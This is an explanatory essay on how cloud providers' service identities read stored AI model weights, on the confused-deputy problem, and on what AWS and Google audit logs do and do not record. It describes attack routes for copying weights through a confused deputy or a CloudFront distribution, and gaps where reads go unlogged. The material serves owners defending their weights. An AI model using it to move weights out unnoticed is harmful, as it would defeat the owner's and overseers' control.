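# Cloud service identities, the confused-deputy problem and the attribution of reads of stored model weights

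## Stored weights, service identities and audit logs

A service identity is a login that a cloud provider creates and controls, and that one of the provider's own services uses to act on customers' files and machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all have them. When a backup service copies a company's files, the request comes from the service, not from an employee of the company. Someone may therefore get the service to use its access for the wrong party, which is called the confused-deputy problem. The customer's logs may also show that a service read a file but not who asked it to.

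Both difficulties are worst for a file that is valuable as a whole and easy to use once copied. The weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it up, fit that description because anyone who copies them can run the model. The owner would want its own logs to show that something had read the file, which service did so, for whom, at whose request, and where the data went.

### Weights as files

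A developer saves a trained model as ordinary files. In Safetensors, a common format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, the first 8 bytes hold a number, N. The next N bytes hold a text header that lists each block of weights with its number type, shape and position, and the weights themselves fill the rest. *Safetensors*, a page from the makers of the machine learning library PyTorch, describes the format as having "no executable content". That protects whoever loads the file from malicious code. It also means that the file cannot check a licence or require a password when opened, so protection has to come from the storage system and any encryption the owner adds.

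The size of the files follows from one multiplication, the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the bytes that each one takes. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, the K2 Team of the Institute of Foundation Models counts 379.167 billion parameters in its largest model and stores each in two bytes:

379.167 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 758 billion bytes, or 758 GB

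The team also published smaller versions, in which it rounded most of the numbers to one byte or half a byte. It rounded only the "routed experts", parts of the network of which the model uses a few at a time. These hold 97% of the parameters, and the other 3% keep their two bytes, so the one-byte version is slightly more than half the size of the original, at about 391 GB. The half-byte version also needs a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 rounded numbers, and comes to about 230 GB. It averaged 91.2% on seven benchmarks, against 91.7% for the full model. A thief who took it would have a model that performs nearly as well, so an owner has to guard the rounded versions as closely as the original. An owner also has to guard checkpoints, the states that a developer saves during training, just as closely. The K2 Team lists 68 checkpoints for this model, which would fill about 52 TB at 758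 GB each.

Some models are larger. *Kimi K3*, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published to describe its open model of that name, gives 2.8 trillion parameters and four-bit weights, or 1.4 TB at half a byte each. A storage bucket on Hugging Face holds a copy of the model as 96 numbered files of about 17 GB each, or about 1.6 TB in all. Scaling factors and parts not rounded to four bits presumably account for the difference. Anyone may download these two models, but their sizes give an idea of how large a closed model is. Reading a model's weights is rarely a single act. A program that loads Kimi K3 from such a bucket sends at least 96 read requests, and more if it fetches each file in pieces.

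Developers who work in the cloud usually keep such files in object storage, a service that holds files ("objects") in named containers ("buckets") and returns a copy to any program whose request passes an access check. AWS's version is S3, Google's is Cloud Storage and Microsoft's is Azure Blob Storage. The S3 request that reads an object is called GetObject.

### Accounts, identities, roles and policies

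Suppose that a developer, Larch, keeps its weights in an S3 bucket named larch-weights. The bucket belongs to Larch's AWS account, which is the unit that AWS bills and within which Larch sets the rules. Google Cloud's nearest equivalent is a project, Azure's a subscription. An identity is anything that can make a request under its own name, whether an engineer, a program or a service. A permission is leave to perform one kind of action. An access policy connects an identity, an action and a resource, and Larch might attach this one to its bucket:

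```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/model-loader"},
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larch-weights/*"
}
```

The policy allows "model-loader", in account 111122223333, to read every object in the bucket. It does not allow model-loader to delete or replace anything. S3 refuses any request that no policy allows, and a policy that explicitly denies a request overrides one that allows it.

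Model-loader is an AWS role, a set of permissions that an identity can take on for a limited time. One kind of policy sets out what the role may do, and another, the trust policy, sets out who may take it on. An engineer at Larch might take on model-loader to restart a server. If Larch names an AWS service in the trust policy, that service can also take on the role, which is then a service role.

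Google Cloud uses the word "role" differently, to mean a named set of permissions that an identity has once an administrator grants them. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the Logs Viewer role lets its holder see the log of changed settings, but seeing the log of data reads in the default log store also requires the Private Logs Viewer role. Someone investigating a theft who has only the Logs Viewer role could search for a read of the weights, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that none took place.

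### Three kinds of reader

When Larch's administrators write policies, the readers they usually have in mind are Larch's own staff and programs. These readers act under identities that Larch created, and the log entry for each request carries a name that Larch can look up. An outsider who steals an engineer's password or access key also appears in the log under the engineer's name.

The provider's services also read the weights, through service identities or through service roles that the customer has let them assume. The software behind these services belongs to the provider, and no one at Larch can question the backup service about an earlier read.

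The provider's staff can also access a customer's data, as when a support engineer looks at it to fix a fault. Google Cloud's ordinary audit logs cover requests to its services, while a separate product, Access Transparency, logs what Google's staff do when they access a customer's content. The absence of an employee's name from the ordinary logs therefore does not prove that no employee looked at the data.

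Services need standing access, meaning permissions they hold all the time, because much of their work happens without a user's request. A service can sometimes borrow the permissions of whoever called it, but a scheduled job such as a backup has no caller. Replication copies each new object to a second region as soon as it arrives, and a malware scanner reads an object after somebody uploads it. Servers that run a model need the weights again whenever one of them restarts or the system adds another. Google Cloud has a class of log, System Event, for changes that its own systems make without direct user action, such as automatically adding machines to a group as load rises. If those machines run a model, each new one has to fetch the weights, though no person requested that read.

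The services that need to read the whole weights file, repeatedly and without supervision, are the ones through which a copy could leave with the least chance of detection. Larch could refuse these services access, but it would then have to build its own programs for backup, scanning and loading, and those would need standing access too.

### What an audit log records

An audit log is the cloud provider's record of requests against a customer's resources. Google Cloud sums up its purpose as answering "who did what, where, and when?" *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the guide to entries in AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, includes a sample. In it, an invented user, Mary_Major, in account 123456789012, ran a command at 21:33:41 on 19 July 2023 to start logging on a trail (a CloudTrail configuration that delivers log entries). The entry records her name, account and access key ID, the network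 address and software the request came from, and the name of the trail.

That entry concerns a setting. Providers log changes to settings separately from reads of stored data, and by default they log only the changes in full. AWS calls the two kinds of entry management events and data events, and CloudTrail's trails record only management events by default. According to AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07*, management events do not capture reads or writes of individual S3 objects. If an intruder rewrote the policy on larch-weights and then downloaded all the files, a trail with default settings would record the policy change but not the download. To record the download, Larch would have had to turn on logging of read events such as GetObject for that bucket beforehand, at an additional charge.

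Google Cloud makes nearly the same distinction. It always writes Admin Activity logs, and customers cannot turn them off. Data Access logs, which cover reads, are off by default for every service except BigQuery, its data-analysis product, because of their size, according to Google Cloud. Even when a customer turns them on, Google Cloud writes no audit entries for resources that are open to all users, so if someone accidentally made a bucket of weights public, the audit logs would not show who downloaded them. Azure's equivalent of the Data Access log is the resource log. Below, "data-read log" refers to any of the three providers' logs of this kind.

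Turning on logging for one kind of storage does not turn it on for the others. AWS divides data events into dozens of resource types, and a customer chooses which ones to log. S3 objects are one type, and snapshots, which are saved copies of a virtual machine's disk, are another. Programs read snapshots with a separate request, GetSnapshotBlock. Weights that Larch has copied onto a server's disk may end up in a snapshot, and a log that covers only S3 would not record a program reading them from there block by block.

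Under the providers' terms, the customer is responsible for having the right log turned on. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the product. A customer that rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the machine's operating system. With S3, AWS runs everything up to and including the storage platform, and the customer manages its data, encryption options and permissions.

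Service identities fit this division poorly. Larch decides whether to give a service permission to read the bucket, but AWS writes the software that determines, for each request, on whose behalf the service is acting. Larch cannot inspect or change that software. Responsibility for the log is split in a similar way. The customer turns it on, pays for it and reads it, but the provider has already decided which facts an entry will contain.

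### Three places and five questions

Weights may be stored in the developer's own account, as Larch's are, where the developer writes the policies and can read the log. They may also be stored in the account of a customer that holds a copy under licence or has fine-tuned a model (trained it further on its own data). Fine-tuned weights can be secret even when the original weights are public. The K2 Team released its models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but a bank that fine-tuned one on its records would have good reason to keep the result private. When a customer stores a closed model under licence from its developer, the log of reads belongs to the customer, and the developer sees only what the customer chooses to share.

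The cloud provider may also hold copies of weights in a provider-operated account, which is an account or project that the provider owns and uses to run a service. Google Cloud writes Data Access audit log entries to the project whose data the caller reads, so the entry for a read of a copy in Google's own project would go to that project, where the customer ordinarily cannot see it.

For a read in any of these places, a log may answer up to five questions:

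1. Does the log contain the read at all?
2. Which service made it?
3. For which account or resource was the service working?
4. Who was the originator, meaning the person, program or account whose request led the service to act?
5. Where did the data go?

From here on, a read is attributable if its log entry is enough to answer all five questions. The third question is needed because one service works for many customers, so its name alone does not establish that it was working for Larch. The fifth is hard to answer even when a person made the read. An entry like Mary_Major's gives the address the request came from, which is a fair guide to where the file first went but does not show where anyone sent it next.

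Later sections apply these questions to each route by which a service can reach a file. A log entry often contains the answers to only some of them. For instance, when one Google service calls another over Google's internal network, Google Cloud replaces the caller's address in the entry with the word "private", even when a user triggered the call. The entry still has a field for the identity that performed the read, which answers the second question, but the address no longer helps with the fourth or fifth. An owner can try to recover the missing information by finding the earlier entry in which a user called the service and matching it to the read. On AWS this takes some care, because CloudTrail's log files list events in no particular order and adjacent entries may be unrelated.

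## The confused-deputy problem

A deputy is a program that has its own permissions and acts at other people's request, such as a compiler on a shared computer or a cloud backup service. The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

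### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

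Users could ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One user had learned the name of the billing file and supplied that:

1. The user ran the compiler, as any user could.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing, because that was the name the user had given.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to files in SYSX. Under its licence, it could.
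4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

Every check was correct. The user had a right to run the compiler, and the compiler had a right to write in SYSX. But the system never checked whether the user had a right to write to the billing file, and the user did not.

Hardy could find no good fix within the compiler. If it refused to write outside the user's directory, it would lose a useful feature. If it refused any name in SYSX, it would turn away people with legitimate access to that directory. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban for each new one. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence. Similarly, a new line in Larch's bucket policy can make an unchanged service dangerous to Larch.

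Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". The user lent it the right to write to the user's files, and the licence gave it the right to write in SYSX. It should have used the licence only for statistics and the user's rights only for debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which right to use.

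*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. An S3 bucket policy that names a service grants much the same kind of authority. The service requests an object by name, and S3 checks whether the policy lets that service read it.

### Passing the right along with the name

Hardy's remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

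Unix has something close to this in its file descriptors, which are references to files a program has already opened. The user's program opens the output file under the user's permissions and passes the open file to the compiler. If the user tries this with the billing file, opening it fails before the compiler is involved.

Miller and colleagues add that removing ambient authority is not enough. They compare separate rights to keys on a ring. A compiler that tried every key until one opened the file would still overwrite the billing records. Programmers have to track what each key is for, which is much easier when the key arrives with the request it belongs to.

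The alternative is to keep access lists and check the originator as well as the deputy. An access list is stored with the resource and lists who may use it, as a bucket policy does. Tymshare tried a version of this by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state whether it was acting under its licence or under the user's rights. A request to open the billing file under the user's rights would fail. The operating system could not require both parties to have permission every time, because the compiler needed to write to the statistics file and users had no right to. Programmers therefore had to choose the right hat for each operation. Some applications needed more than two hats, and Tymshare's system had other kinds of authority besides access to files.

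*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, makes the broader objection that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because necessary information is lost from one message to the next. One of its examples is cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The site checks the visitor's login but has no information about the page that caused the request. The argument holds when a service checks only an access list, but a deputy can pass on the missing information, and the cloud remedies described below depend on its doing so.

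A common criticism of capabilities is that they cannot be revoked once someone else holds them. Miller and colleagues reply that an owner can hand out a capability for a forwarding object instead of the resource, and later switch the forwarder off. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange with Bill Frantz under the heading *Capability Myths Demolished*, Jerry Leichter praised their paper but thought it was a bit of a cheat to answer such complaints with extensions to the model. Redell had already described the forwarder in 1974, however, so it was not invented for this argument.

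For an owner who wants to know who read a file, a more serious complaint is that capabilities do not show who is responsible. A capability works for whoever holds it, so a system can grant a request without establishing who made it. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, by Miller, Donnelley and Karp, presents a protocol called Horton that is meant to limit what programs can do and also keep track of who is responsible. If a storage system gave out plain capabilities without a similar protocol, its log might be no more useful than an access list for answering the fourth question, about the originator.

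### What the formal work proves

Hardy's paper left open whether capabilities stop every confused-deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk showed in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities do not. They defined a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every part of a program runs with somebody's permissions. The attacker writes one part, and the deputy's code runs in another.

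Suppose that the attacker's code is c, and that the memory after the run is H′. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every possible c and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

- **No control.** Any other attacker code c′ would have left the same value in r. If H″ is the memory after that run, H″(r) = H′(r).
- **Direct write.** Some code c″, running with only the attacker's permissions, could have put the same value in r. If H‴ is the memory after that run, H‴(r) = H′(r).

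Hardy's compiler fails on both counts because the user could choose what ended up in the billing file but could not have written it there directly.

Rajani and colleagues proved that access lists and capabilities both prevent code from writing to a location that its own permissions do not cover. Tymshare's system gave the same guarantee, but Tymshare still lost its billing records. In their formal language, access lists stop none of the attacks. Capabilities stop the compiler attack, in which the attacker supplies the name of the target, but fail when the deputy already holds the right to write to the target. The attacker may supply the value, as when a web server copies hostile text into a database, or a true-or-false setting that determines which of two values the deputy writes. Or the place in memory where the deputy looks up its target may contain a capability for a protected location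 from the start.

The paper also tests two versions of provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it and keeps values labeled untrusted out of protected locations. The simpler version tracks only values that the program copies, while the full version also tracks the program's choices between branches.

| What the attacker supplies or exploits | Access lists | Capabilities | Tracking of copied values | Full tracking |
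|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the target | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Value to write | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Choice between two values | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Capability already in memory | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Capabilities are sufficient if the deputy never holds the right to write to anything the attacker wants to change, but the authors concede that this rule makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Full tracking doesn't need this rule, but it adds more run-time overhead and halts some harmless programs. It also needs an exception, which the authors call endorsement, for influence that the programmer intends. For instance, a user of a pay-per-use compiler legitimately affects the bill by submitting a longer program.

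None of these proofs covers the theft of weights, because the definition is about writes. Suppose an attacker gets a backup service to copy Larch's weights into the attacker's own bucket. The only location that changes belongs to the attacker, and some program running with the attacker's permissions could have written those same bytes there. The copy therefore meets the "direct write" condition and is not an attack under this definition.

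A newer proof, in *Type-Confusion Security* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also leaves out confidentiality, but the paper's remedy is close to what cloud providers do. In its example, a currency exchange asks each customer for a payment function, which it calls to collect the customer's money. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function, so the exchange pays out when it should be collecting. The exchange cannot rely on the attacker's description of the function, so when it calls the function, it reports that the call depends on untrusted input. The function accepts only trusted calls and therefore rejects this one. The proof, checked by the program Lean, shows that with checks of this kind, an attacker who ignores the language's rules has no more power than one who obeys them.

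Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, starts from the chain of events between a request and its effect. Let C(q) be the set of actions permitted at the request q, and C(e) the set permitted at the resulting event e. If no step in between adds a permission, then

C(e) ⊆ C(q)

and the request cannot cause anything that was not already permitted when it was made. Queues, timers and long delays make no difference. The proof is short, and most of the difficulty lies in its assumptions. The system must know every causal link between request and effect, and must treat any step that adds permissions as a separate, authorised event. A cloud customer usually lacks such a record. If someone at Larch sets up a weekly backup in March, the log may show the setup in March and a read in June with nothing to connect them.

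### Example Corp and the external ID

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses an invented company, Example Corp, which monitors many customers' AWS accounts to help them reduce costs. Suppose Larch hires Example Corp. Larch creates a role with the permissions Example Corp needs and names Example Corp's account in the role's trust policy. Larch then gives Example Corp the role's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), its full name on AWS. An ARN is not a secret, and knowing it doesn't give anyone the right to use the role.

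A rival of Larch also signs up with Example Corp and enters the ARN of Larch's role instead of one of its own. Example Corp asks AWS for the role. AWS finds Example Corp's account in the role's trust policy and issues temporary credentials, and the rival receives a report on Larch's account. A leaked cost report might do little harm, but a backup company with permission to read larch-weights could give the rival the weights in the same way.

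To prevent this, Example Corp assigns each customer an external ID, say 12345 for Larch and 67890 for the rival. Larch adds its number to the role's trust policy as a condition:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "444455556666"},
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"sts:ExternalId": "12345"}}
}
```

Here 444455556666 stands for Example Corp's account, and AssumeRole is the request to take on a role. Each time Example Corp makes that request, it includes the external ID of the customer it is working for. For Larch it sends 12345, and AWS issues the credentials. When the rival enters Larch's ARN again, Example Corp sends the rival's ID, 67890, and AWS refuses because the policy requires 12345.

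The rival may well know Larch's number, since anyone with permission to view the role can see it. Knowing the number does not help, because Example Corp's software takes it from its own record of which customer is making the request. If customers could choose their numbers, the rival could choose 12345 and gain access. The company acting as deputy therefore has to assign each customer a unique ID. AWS also advises such companies to test each new role without the external ID. If the company can still assume the role, the customer has left out the condition, and the company should not store the ARN until the customer adds it.

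AWS's advice on whether the external ID should be secret is not entirely consistent. It says the ID is not meant to be a secret, but also that customers should not use one that others can guess. In *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, the security company Praetorian recommends protecting the ID like a private key and criticises AWS for recording it in CloudTrail in plain text. Praetorian found that many vendors had made mistakes, and a secret ID is a useful second defence for their customers.

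It tested 90 vendors that used roles to enter their customers' AWS accounts. Of these, 37% had set up the external ID incorrectly, for example by letting customers edit it. A further 15% displayed the ID as fixed but accepted a different value if the testers altered the web page's request. Together, these two groups made up 52% of the vendors, or about 47. When the testers could change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to see whether anything else blocked the attack. Some vendors, for instance, refused to register the same AWS account twice.

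Praetorian's article is undated, and the latest event it mentions is from mid-2019, so the rate today may be quite different. The sample was also not random. Praetorian found many of the vendors while working for its own clients, and most of the vendors sold cloud security services. Such companies should, if anything, do better than average.

### When the deputy is an AWS service

AWS's own services can also be confused deputies. A customer can have CloudTrail deliver its logs to a bucket in a different AWS account, for example to keep all its logs in one place. If Larch has such a bucket, the bucket's policy must allow the service principal cloudtrail.amazonaws.com to write there. A service principal is the name under which an AWS service makes its own requests, and it is the same for every customer. AWS points out that the policy authorises only the service, "and not the actor who configured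 the calling service". A stranger who knows the bucket's name can therefore configure CloudTrail in another account to deliver that account's logs to Larch's bucket. S3 stores the files because the policy allows CloudTrail's request.

Reading matters more than writing for model weights, and Security Risk Advisors' *An Overview of Deputies in AWS* (2024) describes the equivalent attack for reading files through CloudFront, AWS's service for delivering files to users around the world. Suppose Larch uses CloudFront to send model files to paying customers, and its bucket policy lets CloudFront's service principal read the bucket with no further condition. An attacker creates a CloudFront distribution (a delivery setup with its own web address) in another account and names Larch's bucket as the source. When the attacker requests a file from that address, CloudFront fetches it from Larch's bucket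 and delivers it.

An external ID does not help here, because CloudFront reads the bucket under its own name and never assumes a role in Larch's account. Instead, AWS includes in the service's request the account and resource it is acting for, and Larch's policy can check these with condition keys. Like the external ID, this method keeps the access list and relies on the deputy to supply the information the list lacks. It works only if the deputy reports the right customer and the resource's owner has written the check into the policy.

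### Confusion, excess permissions and stolen credentials

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy in a way that helps to separate it from other failures. A user who lacks some privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. The deputy need not have more access than its job demands. As Miller and colleagues put it, the compiler had proper access to the billing file and used it for the wrong purpose.

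Giving a deputy too many permissions is a different fault, and the usual remedy is to remove the ones it does not need. For example, if a malware scanner only has to check customers' uploads but its role covers every bucket Larch owns, a mistake in its settings could lead it to read the weights with no attacker involved. The compiler in Hardy's original story also had this fault, because its licence covered the whole directory when it needed only the statistics file. A narrower licence would have saved the billing records but would not have fixed the confused-deputy problem, because a user could still have destroyed the statistics file by naming it.

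On AWS the two faults can occur together. Security Risk Advisors cite AWS's warning about an employee, Alice, who has no access to S3 but can assign roles to services. If she gives a service a role that can read S3, the service can read files for her. Larch could prevent this by narrowing the role or limiting which roles Alice is allowed to assign.

Someone who steals a deputy's credentials can send requests directly to S3 under the deputy's identity, so the deputy's software plays no part in the read. Praetorian notes that temporary keys for a role work from anywhere unless the customer restricts the networks that may use them. An external ID does not stop a thief who already has such keys, because AWS checks the ID only when issuing them.

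These failures affect the log in different ways, but none removes the entry for a read, so the first question can still be answered if Larch has turned on the data-read log.

A confused deputy also leaves the second answer correct, since the service named in the entry did read the file. The third and fourth answers may be missing, because the entry may not show which customer the service was working for or who made the request. The fifth may be missing too, because the deputy passes the data to someone whom Larch's log need not mention. If the vendor's service is badly built, the third answer can even be false. If the rival gets Example Corp to send 12345, Larch's own external ID, CloudTrail records that ID and the entry looks like work done for Larch.

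Excess permissions do not weaken any of the five answers. The log may even reveal the problem by showing that a scanner read files it did not need.

Stolen credentials make the second answer wrong, because the entry names an identity that someone else was using. The third and fourth answers are then misleading too, since any customer or originator that Larch infers from that identity had nothing to do with the read. The fifth question may be easier to answer than with a confused deputy, because the thief connects to S3 directly and the entry can contain the address that first received the weights.

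## How AWS services read a customer's files and what CloudTrail records

Suppose larch-weights contains a file named part-01.safetensors. An AWS service can read it by four routes, which differ in who gives the service permission and whose permissions S3 checks. These differences determine much of what Larch can learn from CloudTrail.

| Route | Example | Who grants the permission | Whose permissions S3 checks |
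|---|---|---|---|
| Forward access session | Athena, which runs queries on files | Larch, by letting a user or role read the file | The caller's |
| Service role | S3 replication, model hosting | Larch, by creating a role that the service may take on | The role's |
| Service-linked role | Macie, which searches files for personal data | AWS, which writes the role's permissions; Larch agrees by turning the feature on | The role's |
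| Service principal | CloudFront, which delivers files to users | Larch, in the bucket policy | The service's own |

### Finding the read in CloudTrail

Even when Larch has paid to log data events for its bucket, reads of objects are easy to miss. Administrators often look up recent activity in Event history, a page in AWS's console that shows the past 90 days of management events. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, Event history does not include data events, so an administrator who searches it for GetObject will find nothing, however Larch has set up its logging. The reads are in the log files that a trail delivers to a bucket, or in an event data store, a separate database of events that a customer can query.

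CloudTrail delivers data events about every five minutes, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*, but some arrive later. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* describes an "addendum" field, which CloudTrail uses to explain a late entry or supply information missing from an earlier one. If Larch finds no read of part-01 on the day of a suspected theft, it should search again later.

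When the reader and the bucket belong to different accounts, CloudTrail can send an entry to each. Larch receives one as the bucket's owner even if another account owns the object and Larch has no permission to read it. Both accounts need data events turned on.

### Forward access sessions

In a forward access session, a service passes on its caller's identity and permissions when it calls a second service. Suppose that Ana, an engineer at Larch, uses Athena to query a file:

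1. Ana sends Athena a query, and Athena checks whether she may run queries.
2. Athena sends S3 a GetObject request that combines Ana's identity with its own.
3. S3 checks whether Ana may read the file, and refuses the request if she may not.

According to AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025), the caller needs permission at every service in the chain. If Larch has encrypted the file with a key held in AWS's key service, S3 makes its own forward request to have the file decrypted, and the key service checks whether Ana may use the key.

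This prevents the confused-deputy problem for the read. Athena uses Ana's right to read the file, so she cannot get anything through Athena that she could not have read directly. At Tymshare, the compiler's programmers had to choose the right "hat" for each operation, whereas here AWS has made that choice. A service makes these requests only after a user or role has sent it a request, so scheduled backups and model servers that are restarting have to read files another way.

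Athena is itself an unlikely reader of weights, because it queries tables and a Safetensors file is not a table. It is useful as an example because AWS documents both the permission check and the request that starts the query. This is an abridged entry for such a request, from AWS's *Log Amazon Athena API calls with Amazon CloudTrail*:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "IAMUser",
    "arn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:user/johndoe",
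    "userName": "johndoe"
  },
  "eventSource": "athena.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "StartQueryExecution"
}
```

The type field gives the kind of identity that made the request. IAMUser means a named user in an AWS account, here johndoe. CloudTrail leaves out the query text in case it contains sensitive information, but an administrator can retrieve it from Athena with the query's ID. Athena's record of the query also gives the location of the results.

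CloudTrail records the S3 read in a separate entry. AWS does not appear to publish a sample entry for a read made through Athena, but the field definitions indicate what it should contain. S3 authorises the request as the caller's, so the entry should identify the caller. Its invokedBy field should contain athena.amazonaws.com. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, invokedBy holds the name of the AWS service that made a request, and it appears on all four routes. If Ana had downloaded the file herself, the field would be missing.

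The entry is less helpful for finding where the request came from. AWS explains that when a user reaches Athena over the public internet, Athena passes the user's network address to S3, so a bucket policy can limit reads to Larch's office network. But when a service makes a request, CloudTrail normally records the service's domain name instead of an address. The entry for the S3 read may therefore omit the address that S3 checked, and Larch would have to look for it in the entry for the Athena query.

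### Service roles

A service role lets a service work without a caller. To replicate its weights to a second bucket, Larch creates a role, say larch-replication, that can read larch-weights and write to the second bucket. The role's trust policy allows S3's service principal, s3.amazonaws.com, to assume it. An engineer then selects the role in the replication settings of larch-weights.

From then on, S3 uses the role whenever a new object arrives. It checks the role's permissions, not the engineer's, so replication continues even if the engineer leaves the company. Anyone who can edit the trust policy, or assign the role to a new replication rule, can therefore affect who reads the weights, much as Alice could by assigning roles to services. For model hosting, Larch similarly gives SageMaker, AWS's machine learning service, a role that can read the weights, and SageMaker uses the role to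 fetch them when it starts a server.

A service that reads files this way usually leaves two kinds of entry in CloudTrail. When it takes on the role, CloudTrail records an AssumeRole request with the identity type AWSService, because the request came from an account that belongs to an AWS service. When it then uses the role to read a file, the entry for the read has the identity type AssumedRole. AssumeRole entries are management events, so CloudTrail records them by default.

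The two entries can be matched by access key ID. When a service takes on a role, AWS issues a temporary access key and records its ID in the AssumeRole entry. The entry for a later read can contain the same ID, though AWS sometimes leaves the field blank for security reasons. A match confirms which service obtained the credentials and when, but it does not identify a person. In a table of what CloudTrail records after somebody has taken on a role, AWS describes the later requests as having "Role identity only (no user)".

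Details of the role are in sessionContext, the part of an entry that describes a temporary session. Within it, sessionIssuer names the role, and another field gives the time when AWS issued the credentials. The best documented example comes from Lake Formation, an AWS service that controls access to large collections of data. Larch would register a storage location with Lake Formation and supply a role for it, and query services would then read the files with temporary credentials from that role. This is part of a GetObject entry from AWS, abridged:

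```
"sessionContext": {
  "sessionIssuer": {
    "type": "Role",
    "arn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/LFRegistrationRole"
  },
  "sourceIdentity": "V2.111122223333.AROA3EXAMPLEPQR7ST9UVWXY"
},
"invokedBy": "glue.amazonaws.com"
```

Glue, AWS's data-processing service, read the file with the permissions of LFRegistrationRole. Until February 2026, an entry like this identified only that role, which every query on the location shares. The log can now also include the ID of the role that started the query, the string beginning with AROA in the sourceIdentity field. To record this ID, Larch has to change a setting in Lake Formation and edit LFRegistrationRole's trust policy to let Lake Formation set a source identity.

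The AROA string identifies a role, not a person. Each time Lake Formation issues credentials, it writes its own entry, GetDataAccess, which contains the same ID, so Larch can connect the read to the job that needed the data. Larch would then have to find out who started the job.

### Carrying a person's name through a role

The sourceIdentity field can also hold a person's name. A user or program sets it when taking on a role, and it stays the same if that session is used to take on another role. In an example from AWS, a user named John takes on one role with the source identity "John" and uses it to take on a second. If he tries to set a different name for the second, AWS refuses the request. An administrator can require users to give their own user names. Without such a rule, the field may be empty or contain whatever the caller chose to write.

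AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* covers the details for Studio Classic, a workspace where developers write and run machine learning code. By default, CloudTrail identifies a user's requests there only by the workspace's role. This is enough to identify the developer if each has a separate role, but if ten developers share one, any of them could have made a given read of the weights.

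Once Larch turns on sourceIdentity, the entries include the developer's profile name. Training and processing jobs inherit the name, so if Ana starts a training job that reads part-01 four hours later, the entry for that read includes her profile name. The feature does not work in shared workspaces or in sessions that do not derive from the workspace's role. AWS does not list model hosting among the services that pass the name on, so it is unclear whether, when a server reloads the weights in June, the entry would include the name of the developer who set it up in March.

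SageMaker's second way to record a person is trusted identity propagation. According to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), the user's ID appears in a field named onBehalfOf. The document explains how to find the ID in Event history, which doesn't include object reads, so it doesn't show whether S3's entry for a read of the weights also includes the ID.

In an old log, Larch should not take a missing invokedBy field as proof that a person made the request. AWS's guide to logging role requests includes a 2016 entry for an AWS service that used a service role to delete a bucket. The entry has no invokedBy field, and it shows an ordinary network address and gives AWS's command-line tool as the software, so it looks just like a request from an engineer. The entry uses an early version of the log format, and current documentation lists service roles among the cases in which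 invokedBy appears.

Outside companies use roles too, as Example Corp did. AWS now offers them temporary delegated access, which lets a vendor act in a customer's account for a limited time. CloudTrail records the vendor's account number for these actions in a field named invokedByDelegate. Entries for reads through an ordinary vendor role lack this field, so Larch would have to match the read to the AssumeRole entry to find the vendor's account.

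### Service-linked roles

A service-linked role is in the customer's account, but AWS writes its permissions and trust policy, and only the linked service can assume it. Larch agrees to the role by turning on a feature, and in some cases the service then creates the role automatically. Macie, for example, uses a service-linked role to read S3 objects and check them for personal data.

Larch cannot remove permissions from such a role, but it can keep the service out of larch-weights with an explicit deny statement in the bucket policy. The service then cannot do whatever it was meant to do there.

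AWS confirms that invokedBy appears when a service uses a service-linked role, but it does not appear to publish a sample entry for a read of an S3 object through such a role. Since the service assumes the role, the entry should resemble one for a service role, with AssumedRole as the type and the role's name in sessionIssuer. The name is more informative than usual because AWS normally begins it with "AWSServiceRoleFor" and adds the name of the service, and no other service can use the role.

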